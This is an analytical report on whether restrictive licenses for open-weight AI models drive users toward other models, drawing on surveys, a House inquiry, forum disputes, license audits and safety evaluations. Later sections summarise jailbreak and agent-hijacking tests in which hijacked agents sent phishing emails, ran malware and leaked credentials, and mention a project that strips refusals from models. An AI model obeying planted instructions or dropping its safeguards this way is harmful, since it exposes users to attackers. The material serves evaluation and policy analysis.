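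Licenses may help explain another of SlashData's results. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share running them in production rises from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at large enterprises. For open models, it rises only from 53 to 57 percent. SlashData attributes the difference to a lack of good tools for running open models, since large companies should otherwise be able to solve the problem by hiring. Legal review might also contribute, because large companies tend to have more formal approval procedures. But many popular open models have an Apache or MIT license, which needs little review, so legal review is unlikely to be the main explanation.

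Mozilla, which campaigns for open source AI, and the Open Source Initiative both have an interest in showing that buyers care about ownership and terms. Yet the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes adoption to auditability, privacy, security, the ability to modify a model, control over how to use it, and the balance of cost and performance. Several of these advantages depend on the license, but the Initiative describes them as things people want to do with a model.

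Adoption figures from business surveys can't show how much licenses matter. In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, 63 percent of respondents said their organizations used an open source AI model, as did 72 percent of those in the technology industry. These figures don't show whether the organizations considered the license when they chose a model.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

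Company documents can be used to check survey answers. In April 2026, two US House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and reviewed records of the companies' internal evaluations.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined the adoption of Chinese open-weight AI in a joint report published in November. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded that cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models were driving adoption. They also found that American developers offered no open-weight alternative with a competitive combination of price and performance. Smalley (2026), in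 *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, similarly wrote that the models perform well and are cheap and easy to customize.

In their foreword, the chairmen describe licenses as a risk for companies that have already adopted the models. They warn that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which they see as part of a strategy to make money from dependence on Chinese technology.

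But a license also helps determine whether a model is cheap and easy to customize. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A company can lawfully use a customized model this way without a separate agreement only if the license allows commercial use and modification. If Alibaba had required a paid agreement, cost might have become a reason to avoid Qwen.

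A manager who says they chose a model for its "cost" may be partly referring to its license. Surveys that list cost and licensing as separate answers will therefore tend to understate how much the license matters to such managers.

DoorDash's answers also show how much the difficulty of switching can vary within one company. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. For most other uses, it could switch almost immediately, so it could probably move most of its work if a developer introduced unwelcome terms.

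The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and build up American competitors, so they have a reason to stress that American models cost too much. They also investigated only companies that had adopted Chinese models. A company that had rejected one because of its license would not have been an obvious target.

*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports similar reasons from interviews with technology managers. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear lists lower costs, faster responses and less risk that an AI lab will launch a competing product. Rajeev Singh, Smartsheet's chief executive, sees open-weight models as a hedge against price changes in closed ones. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says interest is strongest among companies in regulated industries, which want to keep data on their own machines,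 and companies with enough traffic for costs to matter.

The country where a model was made can matter as much as its license terms. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese models tend to perform better but wasn't sure about offering them to customers. Many of the leading permissively licensed models are Chinese, so a company that rules them out has fewer permissive alternatives and may accept a restrictive American license or go back to a closed model.

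Companies have used open-weight models more even as a few prominent models adopted stricter terms. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway connects applications to many models. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's traffic grew from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. MiniMax and Moonshot tightened their licenses during those months. Gillin attributes the popularity of open-weight models to choice, flexibility and cost, but warns that some licenses limit commercial use.

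### The cost of legal review

Nathan Lambert, who studies the use of open models, treats the license as one of several practical considerations. In Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026), Lambert lists five things to check before investing in a new open-weight model:

- how well it performs for its size
- its country of origin
- its license
- whether popular software supports it properly at release
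- how easily people can fine-tune it

On licenses, Lambert's point is that mid-sized and large companies will be slower to adopt a model if its use needs legal approval.

Lambert predicted that the Apache 2.0 license would "massively boost adoption" of Gemma 4, but also wrote that the model's success would depend entirely on ease of use. Both claims can hold if a license mainly determines whether companies consider a model. Lambert expected many companies to try Gemma 4 because it was good enough, small enough, American and suitably licensed, but whether they kept it would depend on how easy it was to work with. On this view, a bad license can lead companies to rule out a good model.

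Lambert's opinion is informed but not based on measurements of the license's effect. He also has a stake, having helped build the competing Olmo models and launched the ATOM Project, which measures the adoption of open models and campaigns for American ones.

The delay comes from how companies approve software. An engineer who wants to try a model under Apache 2.0 can often go ahead, because the company's lawyers approved that license years ago. A custom license needs a new review. The blog post *Gemma 4's Real Upgrade Isn't the Benchmarks. It's the License* describes the process for older Gemma models: the legal department flags the unfamiliar license, compliance staff read it, and someone in procurement has to approve it. Companies can automate the flagging with software that scans for licenses. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of licenses, gives MiniMax's terms their own identifier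 and files them under "Non-Commercial" in its entry *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*.

Suppose a license review takes 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $6,000. If the model would save the company $100,000 a year compared with the best Apache-licensed alternative, the review is clearly worthwhile. For a small experiment that might save $2,000, an engineer would sensibly choose the Apache model. The review costs about the same in both cases, so a custom license mostly discourages small trials, some of which would have grown into large projects. At $6,000 per review, a company with 25 model families, like DoorDash, would spend $150,000 if every family had its own license and needed a separate review.

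Terms that can change are another problem. Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* notes that some DeepSeek and Grok licenses include acceptable use policies, often on a separate web page, that can change over time. A company using such a model has to keep checking the policy or accept the risk that it has changed, and a cautious lawyer may prefer to reject the model. The blog post about Gemma makes the same complaint about Google's old terms, which Google could update at its discretion.

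Some users check for license files even when the license is a standard one. Google labeled a version of Gemma 4 as Apache-licensed but left the license text out of the model's folder. In the Hugging Face post *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, namton1727 asked Google to add it to make compliance clearer for people who redistribute the model. The user gave no sign of planning to switch to another model.

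The Gemma blog post goes further, claiming that many teams chose Mistral or Qwen over older Gemma models specifically because of the license. That would be direct evidence of displacement, but the blogger names no teams and gives no figures. Gemma's downloads rose after the license changed, but that could be because of the license or because the new model was better.

Legal review could plausibly lead some companies to switch models, but that gives little reason to expect more harm. It affects organizations that employ lawyers and follow their advice. The blogger assumes that individual developers don't read the terms at all. A company that picks Qwen over Gemma to avoid a week of legal work presumably intends to use it for the same lawful purposes, not to get around a ban. Harm could still increase if the substitute made more dangerous mistakes.

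### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3

Complaints about licenses are much stronger in online forums than in company surveys. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator that Stability AI released on June 12, 2024. Its free license didn't allow commercial use, although the company's most popular earlier models had. Independent artists and small businesses had to pay $20 a month for a commercial license that limited how many images they could make, and larger companies had to negotiate their own terms.

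Users began complaining about the images on the day of the release. The model often drew people with twisted bodies or extra limbs, especially when they were lying down. Many users blamed this on Stability AI filtering nudity out of the training data. If they were right, some of the anger was about a side effect of a safeguard rather than the license.

A few days later, Civitai, the main site for sharing modified image models, temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 and everything derived from it. Civitai said the license was unclear, and it worried that Stability AI might gain too much control over models that people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3 or trained on its images. The ban was based only on the license terms, and it affected hobbyists whose use the license allowed.

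On July 5, Stability AI replaced the license. People and companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue could now use the model commercially for free, with no limit on the number of images. The company acknowledged that the model had disappointed users and the license had caused confusion. Civitai lifted its ban.

The model had not changed. On August 1, Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released FLUX.1, and many users moved to it. The table compares their options.

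| Model | Free commercial use of the model | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | No | Poor, especially for people |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, July 2024 | Yes, below $1 million in revenue | Unchanged |
| FLUX.1-dev, August 2024 | No | Much better |
| FLUX.1-schnell, August 2024 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 | Good, but usually below FLUX.1-dev |

Most of the people who moved to FLUX seem to have wanted better pictures. People who modified FLUX mostly chose FLUX.1-dev, which has a non-commercial license, over FLUX.1-schnell, which has looser terms. If the license had been users' main objection, the July revision should have satisfied most of them, and those who still wanted looser terms should have preferred schnell.

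The license may still have done lasting damage. Civitai's ban covered the first weeks after the release, when enthusiasts normally build add-ons for a new model and work around its weaknesses. They had less reason to do this for a model they couldn't share on the main site. But FLUX.1 would probably have attracted many of them anyway once it was available.

### Complaints about MiniMax M2.7

The reaction to MiniMax M2.7 in April 2026 is easier to interpret, because most complaints were about its license and many of the people complaining liked the model. In a Hugging Face thread titled "license", the first user asked whether using the model to write a commercial application required MiniMax's permission. Other users disagreed about the answer because the license defined commercial use so broadly.

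One user described a hobbyist fixing a Linux graphics driver with the model's help. Because companies such as Google and Amazon use Linux commercially, the user thought the fix would breach the license. This reading is doubtful, since the license covers uses "primarily intended for commercial advantage" and the hobbyist only wanted the driver to work. But an unclear clause can deter people even if a court would never apply it to them. In an NVIDIA developer forum thread, *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, another developer warned that anyone who made money with M2.7 or with derivatives of its output risked a ruinous lawsuit.

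Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, joined the thread and linked to a post on X about the license. Another user quoted MiniMax as saying it introduced the new commercial terms because careless hosting services ran degraded copies of its models and customers blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Two users suggested that MiniMax should enforce its trademark against such hosts, which would leave everyone else free to use the model. Lee wrote in the thread that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that a backlash would make the next release harder to defend. If that is true, the realistic alternative to M2.7's license may have been a closed model.

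The clearest threat to leave came from someone who ran MiniMax M2.7 on their own high-end hardware and called it one of the best options of its size. They weren't sure whether the license allowed their work if it might ever earn money, and said they might have to look for another model "just to be sure". They wanted to keep using M2.7 and gave no sign of wanting a less safeguarded model. Another user objected to Lee's description of personal use as having no conditions, because five prohibited activities applied even to personal use.

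MiniMax soon clarified the terms. According to BestHub, a site for developers, Lee confirmed that people could write code with a copy they ran themselves, and the company added a list of free uses to the license. The list included personal coding projects, non-profit organizations and academic research.

In a second Hugging Face thread, much of the anger was about the words "open source" and "modified MIT", which MiniMax had used to describe the model or its license. One user had no objection to proprietary models as long as companies were honest about them. Lee agreed in the first thread that "modified MIT" was a poor choice of words and changed it. Moonshot avoided this argument with Kimi K3 by consistently calling it "open weight". Willison gave the company credit for that, though he criticized its earlier license. Complaints about labeling can be loud without driving many users away from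 a model, since renaming the license resolves them.

The user who started the thread argued that a model isn't open source if people need a lawyer to ship a product with it. Other users defended MiniMax and told the critics to stop complaining about a gift. Another user claimed that Gemma 3 had lost much of the attention it deserved because of its license and predicted that the same would happen to MiniMax, but offered no evidence.

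One commenter explained in some detail how restrictions might lose MiniMax paying customers. Developers try an open model for free, discuss it on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, and may later pay the company to host it. If the license discourages them from trying the model, the company loses the later sales too. Legal review discourages small trials in a similar way, but here the developers themselves decide not to try the model.

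Customers might also keep using a restricted model without negotiating with its developer if they go through a hosting company that has its own agreement. One user said that Anysphere built on a Kimi model through Fireworks AI, which had an agreement with Moonshot, so Anysphere only had to follow Fireworks AI's terms. The user expected MiniMax to make similar deals with hosts.

Forum threads are a poor guide to how many people switch. People who dislike a license have more reason to post than those who accept it, and a company whose lawyers reject a model is unlikely to announce this on Hugging Face. People who plan to use a model for fraud have even less reason to post. Those who threaten to leave may also stay, as many Redis users apparently did after considering Valkey. The threads do show that some people read these licenses closely and that unclear wording can worry them as much as an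 outright ban.

Later in the second thread, a user who wanted to use M2.7 professionally asked Lee to give it the looser license of MiniMax's next model, M3. If MiniMax agreed, researchers could observe a license change with no change in the weights. But by then, many of the companies deterred by M2.7's license might already be using M3.

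## Whether users ignore the terms instead of switching

People who dislike a model's license can also keep using the model and ignore its terms. Others never read the terms. Either way, the license doesn't push them toward another model. The users who complained about MiniMax's license took it seriously, but they are probably unusual. Audits of public models and software suggest that many developers give licenses little attention. But these audits mostly compare labels and files, so they provide little evidence of what people use the models for.

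### Breaches in plain sight

Most use of open-weight models is private, so direct evidence of forbidden use comes mainly from people who publish their work. In November 2024, Reuters reported on an academic paper in which Chinese researchers, including some at the military's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that its policy forbids military use and that it had not authorized the project. The ban on military use is among the clearest terms in Meta's policy, and it evidently didn't stop this project. We can't tell from this case how many other people the ban deterred, because they would have had nothing to publish.

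Developers also openly breach terms that protect a company's business. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes clauses that forbid people to train competing models on a model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have such terms for their closed models, and the Llama 2 license barred people from using its output to improve any other language model. Developers have still published many datasets of answers from OpenAI's GPT models, as well as models trained on those answers, such as GPT4All. They did this openly, so they presumably didn't expect a lawsuit. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead required developers to begin the names of derivatives with "Llama".

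### License changes between a model and its derivatives

In their census of Hugging Face, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared the stated licenses of 320,065 pairs of a model and its derivative. The licenses differed in about 15 percent of the pairs, or roughly 48,000.

To see whether license changes tended to go in one direction, Laufer and colleagues took the 20 most common licenses and counted the changes in each direction between every pair. They drew an arrow in the more common direction. For example, if 80 derivatives of Gemma-licensed models had an Apache label and 20 derivatives of Apache-licensed models had a Gemma label, the arrow would go from Gemma to Apache. The real data produced 140 arrows. The researchers then searched for the order of the 20 licenses in which the most arrows pointed forward. In the best order, 132 arrows and 84 percent of the individual changes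 pointed forward. If the changes had been random, no order could have had much more than half pointing forward.

Gemma's license came first, followed by the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licenses and two RAIL licenses for image generators. Derivatives of Gemma-licensed models that had a different license most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT. The order didn't run strictly from restrictive to permissive, since the Llama 3.3 license and two other RAIL licenses came after MIT, and a non-commercial license came after Apache 2.0.

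Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. That is plausible, but the 15 percent figure includes lawful changes, such as a developer adding restrictions to a model released under Apache 2.0, so it isn't a rate of violations. It also averages over all parent models, many of which were permissively licensed, so the rate for restricted models could be quite different.

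Some developers may not realize they are breaking the terms. Under the Llama 3.2 license, people who modify the model own their modifications, as between themselves and Meta. A developer could easily think this lets them choose any license for the result, when they still have to pass on Meta's terms. Automation might also contribute. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of derivatives had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation, and the same software may sometimes fill in the license.

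Someone who downloads a Gemma derivative labeled Apache sees no use restrictions, so they have no licensing reason to avoid it. Anyone counting downloads by label would count them as a user of a permissively licensed model, even though they are running a version of Gemma.

### Licenses in applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the next step, in which programmers build models into applications. The researchers collected license data for 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python code that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. To exclude projects that merely mentioned a model, they looked for the commands that load one. They found 6,999 of the models in use across about 136,000 projects.

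Of the 362,424 links they found between a model and a project, 35.5 percent had a project license that conflicted with the model's. About 85 percent of these conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific license, such as a RAIL license, used in a project with a permissive license.

The table shows how often projects had the same kind of license as the model they used. The last column gives each kind's share of all project licenses in the study.

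| Model's license | Project licenses of the same kind | Share of all project licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If programmers ignored a model's license, the two percentages in each row would be about the same. For copyleft, the first is four times the second, so some programmers apparently take the model's license into account. Others may have written both the model and the project and given them the same license. Projects almost never include AI-specific terms, whatever model they use.

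The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the terms of an AI-specific license even if its own code has a different license. Under two sets of rules that don't account for this requirement, they found conflicts in only 1.1 and 3.2 percent of the links. They consider those rules inadequate for AI, but their own assumption may be too strict.

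A programmer who publishes only their own code under the MIT license hasn't necessarily relicensed the model it uses. Code that loads a model by name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so the project may contain no copy of the model. Gemma's requirement to pass on its terms applies to people who share the model or a derivative. The application's users may still have to accept the model developer's terms before downloading the weights. In a preliminary check, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of projects using closed models through online services also had permissive licenses, which clearly didn't relicense those models.

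### Why a wrong label doesn't show misuse

Even a genuine license conflict is weak evidence of what an application does. An audit of licenses would flag a recipe app that includes a copy of Llama without Meta's license, but it would pass a tool for harassing people that includes both Llama and the full license.

Jewitt and colleagues also wrote software that recommends compatible licenses, and it found a solution for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and projects. In those cases, the programmer could remove the conflict by changing the project's license, without changing what the application does. Most of the conflicts therefore seem to be paperwork errors.

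Developers neglect this paperwork even when the license requires very little. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licenses require people who redistribute the work to include the license text and any copyright notices. Only 171 of the models (4.2 percent) came with the full text, and just 3.2 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. The researchers searched for files by name and may have missed a few, but the same method found license texts in 92 percent of the applications they examined.

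Large companies did no better. Of 462 permissively labeled models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, only seven included both the license text and a copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, only 5.75 percent preserved the model's copyright notice.

The researchers suggest that the design of the two sites explains part of the difference. On GitHub, programmers expect to see a license file among a project's other files. On Hugging Face, developers usually state the license in the model's description.

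Hardly anyone objects to including a copy of the MIT license, so the most likely reasons for leaving it out are habit and ignorance. These could also explain many of the missing Llama and RAIL terms. Leaving out required text also creates a legal risk, because the license may not permit redistributing the model without it. A company that switches to an Apache-labeled model to avoid legal review may therefore still need one.

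### Who could enforce a license

A developer has to find out about a breach before it can enforce its terms. OpenAI banned an account whose owner had used one of its closed models to imitate Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate. The developer of an open-weight model, however, sees only what users publish and what other people report. Meta's policy for Llama 4, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, asks the public to report violations.

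Companies that host models for others are much easier to watch because they advertise what they offer. Moonshot can look up which companies sell access to Kimi K3 and check whether the large ones have signed agreements. Commercial limits on hosting should therefore be harder to ignore than most use restrictions.

If a developer discovered a breach, its legal position would be uncertain. Courts have enforced the conditions of open source software licenses through copyright. In 2024, a French appeals court ordered the telecom company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for model weights, because a court could consider the weights purely functional and therefore not protected by copyright.

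The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked to accept the terms is probably bound, but someone who got the weights from a friend or an unofficial copy may not be. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. A victim of harassment isn't a party to the license, so they would normally have to rely on other laws.

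As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use clause, even though there was clear evidence of misuse and the companies had ample money for lawyers. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney, without relying on a license, sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley would generally prefer this approach, with legislators deciding which uses of AI to forbid.

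Legislation can also require a developer to enforce its license. Under California's AI Transparency Act, companies that license certain generative AI systems must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Meta can end the Llama 3 license for any breach and demand that the user delete the model, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Revocation would matter to a business that operates publicly, but much less to someone with a private copy.

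Legal notices are cheaper than lawsuits. In a March 2023 notice, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the leaked LLaMA weights, and asserted that most or all copies of the project also infringed its rights. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually stopped sending such notices as the model spread and recipients began to contest them. The notice concerned unauthorized copying, so it doesn't show that Meta could have stopped people from using the model in ways its license forbade.

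Heretic, a project known for removing refusals from language models, received a more recent notice. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, a firm representing Meta contacted the project in 2026. Heretic then removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. Techyon doesn't specify which terms Meta relied on. Anyone who had already downloaded the models could keep them, and the project announced plans to distribute its models without depending on a single host.

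The notice may have made altered versions of Llama harder to find, but Heretic removed only its Llama derivatives. People who wanted a model without refusals could still look for altered versions of other models, including those under Apache 2.0, which doesn't forbid removing safety measures. Enforcing the license could therefore push some users to other models when they would have stayed with Llama if everyone ignored the license.

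### What hosting sites can do

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model without waiting for a court. When Slingshot AI complained about a repository, a staff member wrote in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* that the site must remove access to material after receiving a copyright notice. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the complainant then has 14 business days to start legal action, after which Hugging Face may restore the material.

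Hugging Face has also enforced use restrictions. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, note that the company's content policy covers material that violates "an applicable License". In 2023, the site removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited the ban on "religious and political activities" in the license of the voice software the model used. The company later said the rights holder had requested the removal.

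This example supports the claim that license clauses give hosts grounds to act, but it also shows that a host can misapply them. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site still hosted similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president. A broad clause can leave much to the judgment of whoever handles the complaint.

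Hosts can also act without a license clause. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech, before it had a content policy suited to such cases. Its later policy bans harassment, malware and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, so a license clause against these uses adds little to the host's power.

Removing a model from one site may achieve little once other people have copied it. Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM 2 model within hours because it had missed a required safety test, but users had already uploaded copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users then organized to move more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging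 Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models were the same as before, so the users had only changed hosts.

### Clauses as norms

Supporters of RAIL argue that a clause can be useful even if nobody sues over it. People follow many rules that are rarely enforced, and a well-meaning user can learn from a license what the developer considers unacceptable. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face has promoted OpenRAIL licenses partly to spread norms among AI developers.

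McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, offer some evidence that developers want such norms. They put a tool online that let people build a RAIL license from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. In 14 months, people created more than 300 licenses with little advertising. But a norm also has to influence the people who use the developers' models.

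The same researchers found RAIL-type terms on 12.1 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face. Their earlier paper put the share at 24 percent in January 2024. The two counts may not use identical categories, but they give no sign that such terms are becoming standard. The GitHub audit also suggests that people who use an application may never see the terms of the model inside it.

McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that tools for tracking whether people follow the terms are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a project uses a model with a RAIL license, but usually not whether the project is a tutoring program or a disinformation campaign. They suggest creating channels for public complaints and developing fingerprinting, which would help a developer recognize a disguised copy of its model, and watermarking, which would leave a detectable pattern in the model's output.

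These methods could help with text or images posted publicly, but they would help less with private uses, such as screening job applicants, because the developer would never see the output. A watermark also identifies only the model, so the developer would still have to find out who used it and whether they broke the terms. McDuff and colleagues worry that without better tools, people will become cynical about the licenses and violate them more often.

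### The burden on people who comply

People who ignore a license's terms keep using the model as they would have without those terms. If most malicious users do this, restrictions will do little to reduce deliberate misuse, but they also won't drive much of it to less safeguarded models.

The license still disadvantages everyone who follows it. A European company that follows the Llama 4 terms can't build its own product on the multimodal models, while a less careful competitor can download an unofficial copy.

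Better enforcement would reduce this unfairness, but it would also make users more likely to switch models. Now, someone who wants to break a rule in private has little reason to look for another model. If developers could reliably trace violations, some of these people would give up and others would move to a model whose license allowed what they were doing.

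## Whether permissively licensed models are less safeguarded

When a license leads someone to switch models, the effect on harm depends partly on the new model's safeguards. Tests from 2025 and 2026 don't support the displacement argument's assumption that models with looser licenses generally have weaker safeguards. Permissively licensed models include some of the hardest to misuse and some of the easiest, and the results vary more with the developer and release date than with the license. People can lose more protection by moving from a hosted service to a copy on their own hardware than by moving between two open-weight models.

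### What the safety tests compare

Most tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers often add jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Other tests cover AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in material an agent will read. For example, an agent summarizing a company's inbox might open a message with instructions to send out passwords.

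Refusals matter most when the user is malicious, while resistance to hijacking protects well-meaning users from attackers. A company that switches models after a legal review probably won't ask the new model for malware, but an attacker might hijack it. For that company, the relative harm after switching (*r* in the formula) depends more on hijacking and ordinary mistakes than on refusals.

Developers can also test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and hosting companies can add filters and monitoring afterward. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results, so pre-release tests are hard to compare.

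### Government tests of Chinese models

The results of CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models, all under the MIT license, best fit the displacement argument. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

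But one of the four American models in the evaluation was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, permissively licensed models were among both the most and the least compliant in the test. The other three American models were closed, so the evaluation mostly compared open Chinese models with closed American ones and can't isolate the effect of a license.

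CAISI also had a political assignment. The president's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Political pressure might have influenced which comparisons CAISI emphasized, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model released in June 2026, found a much smaller gap in some areas. GLM-5.2 probably has the MIT license, since Z.ai used it for GLM-5 and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* catalog page lists it for a later model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective one against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software generated new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer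 than the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers worded a request. It refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

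The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test.

Kimi K3 has a stricter license than GLM-5.2, but its safeguards did no better on similar work. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it shortly before Moonshot released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

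K3 was also more capable. It scored 32 percent on a test of exploit development, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. An attacker who chose GLM-5.2 over K3 because of its looser license would therefore be using a model with similarly weak safeguards for this kind of task and less ability to do damage. In that case, *r* would probably be below 1.

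### Comparisons between open-weight models

Academic studies test many more open-weight models under the same conditions. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 open and closed models. The table shows some of its results, with licenses and release dates added. The first score combines nine tests of how a model handles harmful or toxic material, and the second combines three sets of jailbreaks. Both are out of 100, and higher scores mean safer models.

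| Model | Release | License | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google, US) | June 2024 | Google's terms | 97.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, US) | December 2024 | Llama license | 94.1 | 47.8 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, US) | December 2024 | MIT | 99.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, US) | March 2025 | Google's terms | 92.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, US) | April 2025 | Llama license | 94.5 | 56.4 |
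| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek, China) | May 2025 | MIT | 97.4 | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba, China) | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 85.6 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, US) | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 97.4 | 73.6 |

The full results cover 25 open-weight models from these families, leaving out versions that other developers retrained. The 15 permissively licensed models average 76 on jailbreaks, and the 10 restrictively licensed ones average 55. On harmful requests, the two groups are nearly equal, at 93.5 and 94.7. Judged by these averages alone, permissive licenses might seem to go with stronger safeguards.

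Release date is a better explanation. All the restrictively licensed models came out by April 2025, and most of the permissive ones came later. The two older permissive models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored about the same on jailbreaks as the restrictive models of their time. The permissive average also depends heavily on Alibaba, which made seven of the 15 models. Without Qwen3.5, the average falls to 67.

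The developer's country doesn't explain the differences either. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5 are both Chinese, but their jailbreak scores are nearly 48 points apart. The scores of Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss, both American, are 44 points apart. The sample is too small to separate every factor, but neither kind of license has a clear advantage once we compare models of similar age.

Scores also vary between tests of the same model. Qwen3.5 27B has the lowest score in the table for harmful requests because it did badly on two of the nine tests, the ones covering content moderation and toxicity. It scored above 98 on each of the other seven.

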